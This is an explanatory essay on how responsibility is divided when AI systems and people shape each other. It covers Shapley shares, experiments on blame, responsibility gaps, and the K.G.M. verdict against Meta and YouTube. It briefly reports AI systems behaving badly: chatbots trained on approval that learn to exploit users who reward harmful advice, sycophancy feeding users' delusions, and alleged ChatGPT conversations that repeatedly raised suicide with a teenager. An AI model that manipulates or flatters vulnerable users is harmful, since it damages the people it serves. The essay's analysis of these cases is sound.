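| Neither | 0 |
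| Recommender only | 0 |
| User's own pull only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

Removing the recommender lowers the appetite by 8 hours, and removing the user's own pull lowers it by 10. These reductions add up to 18 hours, but the whole appetite is only 10 hours.

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, always gives shares that add up to the total. To calculate it, we bring in the parties one at a time, record how much each adds to the total on joining, and average over every possible order. The recommender adds nothing if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its share is 4. The user's own pull adds 2 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is 6.

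The user's 6 hours consist of the 2 they would have wanted anyway and half of the other 8. Those 8 hours appear only when both parties are present, and the Shapley value splits any such joint amount equally. An equal split is fair between business partners who have each agreed to contribute, but here the user contributed only by having a taste.

If we take the user's settled 2 hours as given, we attribute the whole 8-hour rise to the recommender. The company could object that the rise also required a user whom videos can influence (the 0.4 in the first equation). If we count that as the user's contribution, the user and the recommender are each responsible for 4 of the 8 hours.

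Counting the parties differently changes the result again. Suppose the developer and the recommender system are separate parties, and the appetite rises only if both are present. Each then has a share of 2.67 hours, and the user has 4.67. The company's side now has 5.33 hours instead of 4, although only the number of parties counted has changed.

| What we divide | Parties | Company's side | User |
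|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 hours | Recommender, user's own pull | 4 | 6 |
| All 10 hours | Developer, system, user's own pull | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| The rise of 8 | Recommender | 8 | 0 |
| The rise of 8 | Recommender, user's susceptibility | 4 | 4 |

The third row is the most defensible baseline for a complaint about the rise, because nobody is complaining about the first 2 hours. Counting a person's susceptibility against them is also a bit like saying that someone contributed to the theft of their wallet by owning it. The case for the fourth row gets stronger if the user knew how the loop worked and could easily have stopped it. But that case depends on the user's knowledge, and the Shapley calculation has no term for what anyone knew.

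### What each party ought to have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly object that Shapley division can blame a party simply for contributing most to a task. They prefer to judge parties by what each party should have known. They say earlier frameworks fail to do this, which is a little unfair to Chockler and Halpern, whose example of the doctor does consider what the doctor should have known.

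Their framework covers an AI system that decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. One of their case studies is a language model that grades essays. They first measure how much more often this arrangement goes wrong than a person working alone would, and discount the difference for the time or money it saves. For any particular mistake, they then ask whether the person alone would have made it too:

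- If the person would have made the same mistake, and the system passed the case on, the person is responsible.
- If the person would have made the same mistake, but the system decided alone, the system is responsible together with whoever designed the rule for passing cases on.
- If the person would have got it right, the system and that designer are again responsible.

The middle rule is the surprising one, because passing the case on would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend it by arguing that a responsible system should always consider asking for help, even if the help turns out to be useless. The rule drops the causal condition that Beckers and most lawyers insist on. But it fits the common reaction that the company was wrong to hide what it knew about its users' future tastes, even if they would have ignored a warning.

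The framework has a problem in a loop because it depends on what the person would have decided without the system. A teacher who has read a thousand machine-graded essays may have started to grade as the machine does. The teacher would then make the machine's mistakes, so mistakes that were once avoidable would count as inevitable. The more the system had influenced its reviewers, the more of its passed-on errors would be theirs. Qi and colleagues consider only acyclic models, so this problem doesn't arise. An assessor could compare the system with the teacher as they were before they began using it, which is the same approach as judging a recommender by the user's old tastes.

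### How people divide responsibility

In follow-up experiments with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their bank-hacking scenarios, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a human carried it out. When the AI system only asked for money and the human decided to hack, people rated the human's causal role at 92 out of 100 and the AI system's below 30. When the AI system explicitly ordered the hacking, they still rated the human at 83 and the AI system at 57. In the earlier experiments, an AI system that obeyed the same order from a human was rated at only 62. Obeying orders seems to excuse a machine more than a person. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to people's belief that a human could have refused.

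Another 160 people read a version that included the developer. In one story, the company had discovered in testing that its system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. A user then ordered an attack. People rated the developer about as much of a cause as the user, and better able than the user or the AI system to foresee the result, but they blamed the user more. In the other story, the company had skipped the tests and the user had asked only for money. People rated that developer about as much of a cause as the AI system.

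Mentioning the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI system, even though the user now also left the system unsupervised, which ought to have raised the ratings of the user. Splitting the AI system into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out had a similar effect. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so raising one party's rating did not require lowering another's. Even so, they seem to have done informally what the Shapley calculation does when another party is added.

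Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), used a case closer to a conversational assistant. Their 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to a therapist through a service that a clinician had recommended. In different versions of the story, the therapist was a chatbot or a person on a helpline, and was warm, followed a script or was uncaring.

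People judged the chatbot and the human therapist equally causal and equally blameworthy. But when the human therapist was uncaring, they blamed the therapist far more than the founder who had trained that therapist. They made no such distinction between the chatbot and its developer, whatever the chatbot's manner. They also thought the developer could foresee the harm better than a scripted or uncaring chatbot could. A human employee apparently shields an employer from blame in a way that a chatbot doesn't.

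*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg) comes closer than any other study to testing a back-and-forth. In its simulation, a human and an AI system share a car that must cross an 8-by-8 grid of streets in time for work. The human has information about road closures, and the AI system has information about traffic. At a random moment, the AI system prompts the human to decide who should drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys, all of which ended late, and rated each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100.

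The journeys came in pairs that differed only in a traffic jam on the road not taken, which determined whether the opposite decision would have got them there on time. When it would have, people rated the human about 6 points more responsible on average, though the data are also compatible with no effect. People also held the human more responsible when the decision had been unwise given what the human knew at the time. The AI system's responsibility ratings did not depend on that decision, and their averages correlated almost perfectly with how long it had driven (0.96).

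The best predictor of average ratings of the human's responsibility was a formula that combined how likely the opposite decision had been with whether it would have worked. But for 21 of the 50 participants, the best predictor was how long the human had driven. So people disagree about what responsibility depends on, even in a task this simple.

These are all experiments on chains or something close to them. Control of the car changes hands at most once, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest studying more frequent exchanges. None of the stories has an AI system that acts on a person, responds to how the person has changed and then acts on them again. Nobody has tested whether people would judge a recommender by the hours it showed and a viewer by the decision to keep watching, as they judged the two drivers. They may well not, because a viewer's decision to keep watching partly results from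 what the recommender showed them.

### When nobody seems responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways nobody could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame the manufacturer or operator, and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

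One reply is that people who release a machine they can't predict are responsible for taking that risk. This reply relies on tracing again, as does Jonathan Hall's proposal for trading firms. Fischer and Tognazzini's standard doesn't require a developer to have foreseen the exact behaviour. Researchers have shown that training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to exploit the few users who reward harmful advice, so a developer who trains a chatbot this way now can foresee that kind of result, though not the particular victim.

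Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is any responsibility gap, because blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. We can also demand an explanation or insist that they put things right. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in the same year that there are at least four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to those it affects, nobody who answers for it to the public, and nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm. Closing one gap doesn't close the others, since a company could pay for a harm without being able to explain it.

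Carro and Lagnado observe that their participants remained willing to hold developers responsible even for a highly autonomous system. This is evidence that people don't feel a responsibility gap, but it doesn't refute Matthias, who claimed that such blame would be undeserved.

In the small model, anyone with the two equations can work out that the appetite will reach 10 hours. The company could therefore have foreseen the result, so any responsibility gap is mostly an illusion. It appears because each party's conduct looks reasonable given the other's. A real gap is more likely in a market where a hundred firms' trading agents all respond to the same signal and no firm could have known how the others had designed theirs.

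### Judging the whole loop by where it can go

Basir proposes judging a system by the states it can reach rather than by its individual steps. Society first lists the states it considers unacceptable. A system is then responsible if and only if no sequence of permitted steps leads from its starting point to one of those states. Basir gives the example of a platform that generates posts, promotes the ones that do well and retrains on the resulting clicks. Together, these steps can lead to a feed with little variety and more content than its human overseers can handle.

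Basir makes this checkable with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur. The tokens represent what has accumulated, such as a backlog of posts waiting for review. A designer marks some arrangements of tokens as forbidden, then adds limits and approval gates until no sequence of events can produce a forbidden one.

Suppose an appetite above 6 hours is unacceptable in the small model. The recommender then fails at *g* = 1, because the appetite rises above 6 hours in week 8. It would pass at any *g* up to about 0.83. It would also pass at any *g* with a firm limit of 5 hours shown a week, because the appetite could then never exceed 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Neither check requires dividing the 10 hours between the parties or deciding whose preferences are authentic.

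Basir insists on firm limits of this kind because a penalty in the system's objective only makes a bad state less attractive. Basir argues that if the state is still reachable, a system that runs for long enough will eventually reach it. But that may take so long that it doesn't matter. The strict definition is also hard to apply to a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, since it has a tiny chance of producing almost any sentence. A workable definition would have to allow a small probability of reaching a bad state, and somebody would have to decide what probability is acceptable.

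The limits also have to hold for every user. The safe value of *g* falls from 0.83 to 0.75 for a user who gets 1.2 hours of new appetite a week from other sources instead of 1. A user who gets more than 3 hours from other sources would pass 6 hours even without a recommender. Strictly by the definition, the loop fails for that user although the recommender did nothing, because the test shows where a loop can go without identifying who caused it.

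Basir's account identifies changing a system's structure as a job that somebody has to do before any harm occurs. It assigns the job to whoever has legitimate authority over the system, but leaves open who that should be. For the recommender, the company is the obvious candidate, since the user can't even find out what *g* is.

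## How courts and regulators assign liability

Courts regularly decide who must pay for a harm with several interacting causes, and they have no formula for dividing it. In a California negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in causing the harm. Under the standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), conduct meets this test if reasonable people would say that it played a part in the harm. A remote or trivial part isn't enough, but the conduct doesn't have to be the only cause.

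Judges normally apply the but-for test, but they leave it out when independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as with the two arsonists. In a cigarette case, a California appeal court extended this exception to harms that several different combinations of causes could have produced. The eight videos in the small model fit that description because any five of them would have been enough to produce the harm.

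A court would rarely need to count videos, though, because "conduct" here means the culpable acts or omissions that the plaintiff complains of, and a user could complain about the recommender's whole policy. The court would then compare the recommender with one that a reasonably careful company would have run, not with having no recommender. If a careful company would have set *g* at 0.5, the appetite would have settled at 3.33 hours instead of 10, so the negligence accounts for 6.67 hours of the 8-hour rise.

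Suppose an appetite above 5 hours makes people ill. A user who gets 1.6 hours of new appetite a week from other sources would have settled at 5.33 hours even with the careful recommender. The company could say that this user would have become ill anyway. The user could reply that they actually settled at 16 hours and became much more ill.

The plaintiff has to show that the system more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence were an experiment measuring average effects, the outcome would usually have to become more than twice as common before the system probably caused a particular person's case. The experiment on X's feed changed views of the Trump investigations by much less than that. Jurors can also use testimony, documents and ordinary experience.

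### Dividing damages by fault

Once a jury finds that a defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, the defendant can't avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) states explicitly. In the flash-crash example, a jury could find that all three causes were substantial factors, even though their contributions add up to more than the total fall.

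Courts divide responsibility later, under the rules on *comparative fault*. In California before 1975, a plaintiff's negligence could defeat a claim entirely, but now it only reduces the damages. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove that the plaintiff was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. If the damages are $100,000 and the jury assigns the plaintiff 20% of the responsibility, the plaintiff gets $80,000.

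These percentages add up to 100, as Shapley shares do, but they depend on fault as well as causation. Someone who contributed to the harm without doing anything wrong gets no share, so a user's susceptibility to videos doesn't count against them. However, nobody can check the figures. Two juries could hear the same evidence and assign the same party 20% and 40%, without either making an identifiable mistake.

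The percentages also affect who bears the risk that one defendant can't pay. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *Who Goes on the Verdict Form* (2016) explains that since 1986 each defendant in California has owed only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for emotional distress. For economic losses such as medical bills, a plaintiff can still recover the whole amount from one defendant.

### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

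The first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury tested these rules on something close to a feedback loop. The plaintiff, K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at trial. *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, though *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives 11 for Instagram. She claimed that the apps' design had addicted her and worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. TikTok and Snap, which she also sued, settled before the trial.

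Her lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. She also cited algorithmic recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). But Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Calvert's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026) reports that the jurors were told they couldn't hold a company liable for showing or recommending other people's content. They could consider the features that kept her watching, but not the platforms' choice of what to show her, which is the part the small model describes.

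The companies argued that this distinction was unworkable because infinite scroll can only hurt someone by leading them to content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl disagreed in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to trial. She reasoned that even if the user would not have been harmed without the content, a feature that drew the user into compulsive viewing could still be a substantial factor in the harm. Kuhl also pointed to evidence that the way Instagram "interacted with K.G.M. over time" had contributed to her injury, regardless of why she first used it.

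At trial, Meta argued that the plaintiff's life would have gone much the same without Instagram. Her father had left when she was 3, her sister had been hospitalized with an eating disorder, and her records described abuse at home. Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint*, reports that one of her therapists had never diagnosed an addiction to social media but believed it had contributed to her problems. That testimony was consistent with Meta's statement that no therapist had identified social media as "the cause", but the jury only had to find that it was *a* cause. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared its role to that of baking soda in a cupcake, which contains very little of it but wouldn't rise without it.

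YouTube compared itself to television and said the plaintiff had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that both companies also presented their platforms as somewhere she went to cope. Their explanation and hers could both be true, since unhappiness may have led her to the apps and the apps may have made her unhappier, forming a loop. The substantial-factor test let the jury find for her without deciding which came first.

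On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that they had failed to give adequate warnings, and that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in the plaintiff's harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000, and another $3 million in punitive damages. A verdict required nine of the twelve votes. The jury split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages and their division, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design*.

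### What the 70% measures

The jury assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility it divided between Meta and YouTube. The *Verdict Form* on damages had a line for each company's percentage, and the two had to total 100%. It had no line for K.G.M., her family, TikTok, Snap or any other cause, so the jury did not find that Meta was responsible for 70% of K.G.M.'s problems.

California law allows more than two lines. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants* (2025) says that a jury can assign shares of responsibility to the plaintiff and to people or companies outside the trial, including defendants who have settled. But a defendant generally has to prove that the other party was at fault. With only two lines, her family's conduct could affect whether the companies were liable or how large the damages were, but the jurors could not assign her family a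 percentage of them. If the jurors had assigned half of the responsibility to others and kept the same ratio between the companies, Meta would have owed $1.05 million in compensation instead of $2.1 million.

Critics of the verdict think it gives too little weight to the user's own choices. Calvert quotes the columnist George Will, who objects to treating individual agency as "flimsy", and the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people coming back. One reply is that a recommender learns what works on each viewer, whereas a cliffhanger is the same for everyone. That reply would be good in a case about recommendations but is weaker here, because the jury had to disregard the recommendations, and autoplay and infinite scroll are much more like cliffhangers.

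On 9 June, Kuhl denied Meta and Google's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, and rejected their Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Kuhl found enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor, which did not require agreeing with the jury, according to the ruling as quoted by the plaintiff's lawyers in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Section 230 is likely to be the main issue on appeal, and the companies could win on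 it without overturning the jury's finding on causation.

Thousands of similar claims are pending, and one verdict is a poor guide to how they will end. The second plaintiff due for trial in Los Angeles settled with the other companies, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*.

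### Lawsuits over conversations with ChatGPT

A chatbot generates its own replies, so its developer can't as easily blame other people's content. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They blame design choices, including the chatbot's memory, humanlike manner and readiness to agree.

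In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. The company said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Seven more suits filed against OpenAI that month alleged further suicides and delusions. All of these accounts are allegations from court papers, not findings.

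Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If a company's own software flagged the pattern, as alleged, the company would struggle to call it unforeseeable, at least from then on. Foreseeability doesn't establish causation, however. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions. That rule fits badly if the conversations helped produce the decision, as the plaintiffs allege.

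A developer can also argue that it had no duty to warn. On the warning claim in K.G.M.'s case, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta required jurors to decide whether the company knew or should have known of a danger, whether it should have known that users wouldn't realise it, and whether a reasonable operator would have warned them. A chatbot company might say that everybody knows a chatbot can be wrong. It might also cite the simulations in which users who understood sycophancy still fell into delusional spirals, to argue that a warning wouldn't have prevented the harm. But that argument would be risky, because it suggests that the design itself needed to change.

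To test whether a different design would have helped, an expert could give a safer model the recorded conversation up to any message and see how it replies. The expert still couldn't tell how the user would have responded to the new reply.

In May 2025, in an early ruling on chatbots, a federal judge let most claims proceed in a case against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The defendants later agreed to settle, so no jury applied that distinction. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that the distinction may do little to limit liability, because almost everything a chatbot does reflects some design decision.

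Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

### The European Union's rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

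In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after release affects the product. Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. So a company that keeps retraining its recommender can't rely on the system having been safe at launch.

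The directive also helps with proof:

- If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

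The company can rebut each presumption. Complexity of this kind includes having to explain how an AI system works internally, which a user of a recommender would otherwise have to do. But the second presumption may not help much with injuries like K.G.M.'s, because depression and anxiety have many common causes and aren't typical of any one defect.

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A third party's act doesn't reduce what the company owes the claimant. On facts like K.G.M.'s, the family's conduct therefore wouldn't normally reduce her compensation, provided the defect was also a cause of the harm.

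The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a user who came to want 10 hours of use instead of 2 would have no claim for that change in preference alone. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, also exclude the content of digital files from the definition of a product, so a European court might face a version of the American argument over design and content.

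### Bans and duties that apply before an injury

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

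The ban covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, as well as those with that objective, and under the recitals nobody needs to have intended the harm. As with market manipulation in Europe, this removes the need to look for intent inside the system. But the recitals make an allowance for distortion caused by outside factors beyond the company's control. In a feedback loop, a company could argue that the user's own reactions are such factors. That argument should fail where earlier users reacted the same way, since the company could then have foreseen the reaction and designed for it.

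A regulator enforcing the ban still has to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. Enforcing the Digital Services Act requires less proof. The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent annual audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

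The European Commission has used its powers under the Digital Services Act against addictive design. In August 2024 it legally bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching and liking videos. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Act. It said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could lead to compulsive use, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Unlike the Los Angeles jury, the Commission could consider the recommender along with the features around it. TikTok can contest the preliminary view, which isn't a finding of breach.

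### What each approach leaves to prove

Someone who sues over a past injury has to connect the system to their own illness. K.G.M. relied on her own testimony, expert opinion and company documents, and two jurors were still unconvinced. The Commission, by contrast, can enforce a duty to manage risk without finding anyone whom TikTok made ill, and it can require a change that helps users who would never sue.

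A regulator has to show how common the harm is, whether a platform's precautions are adequate, and whether a proposed change would help. Average effects are the right evidence for these questions. A regulator can get better evidence than a plaintiff can by having a company randomly assign which users get a feature. Such trials can still miss slow changes and effects on a small group of users.

Assessments can also come too late. At *g* = 1, a user who starts at 2 hours has an appetite of 7.97 hours after 13 weeks and 9.97 hours after a year, so the change is almost complete by the time of an annual assessment. A company can do better by using the records of earlier users to predict what will happen to new ones, and a conversation that goes wrong within days needs checks while it is happening.

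The two approaches can also supply each other with evidence. Waughn (2026), in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims*, notes that Meta's internal research helped the plaintiff argue that the company knew about the risks, and that new laws increasingly require companies to write such documents. A company might respond by doing less research into its risks. The Los Angeles jury could hold Meta responsible for what it should reasonably have known, but a plaintiff then has to prove what the missing research would have found. Compulsory risk assessments make enforcement easier, because a regulator can penalise a company for not doing the research.
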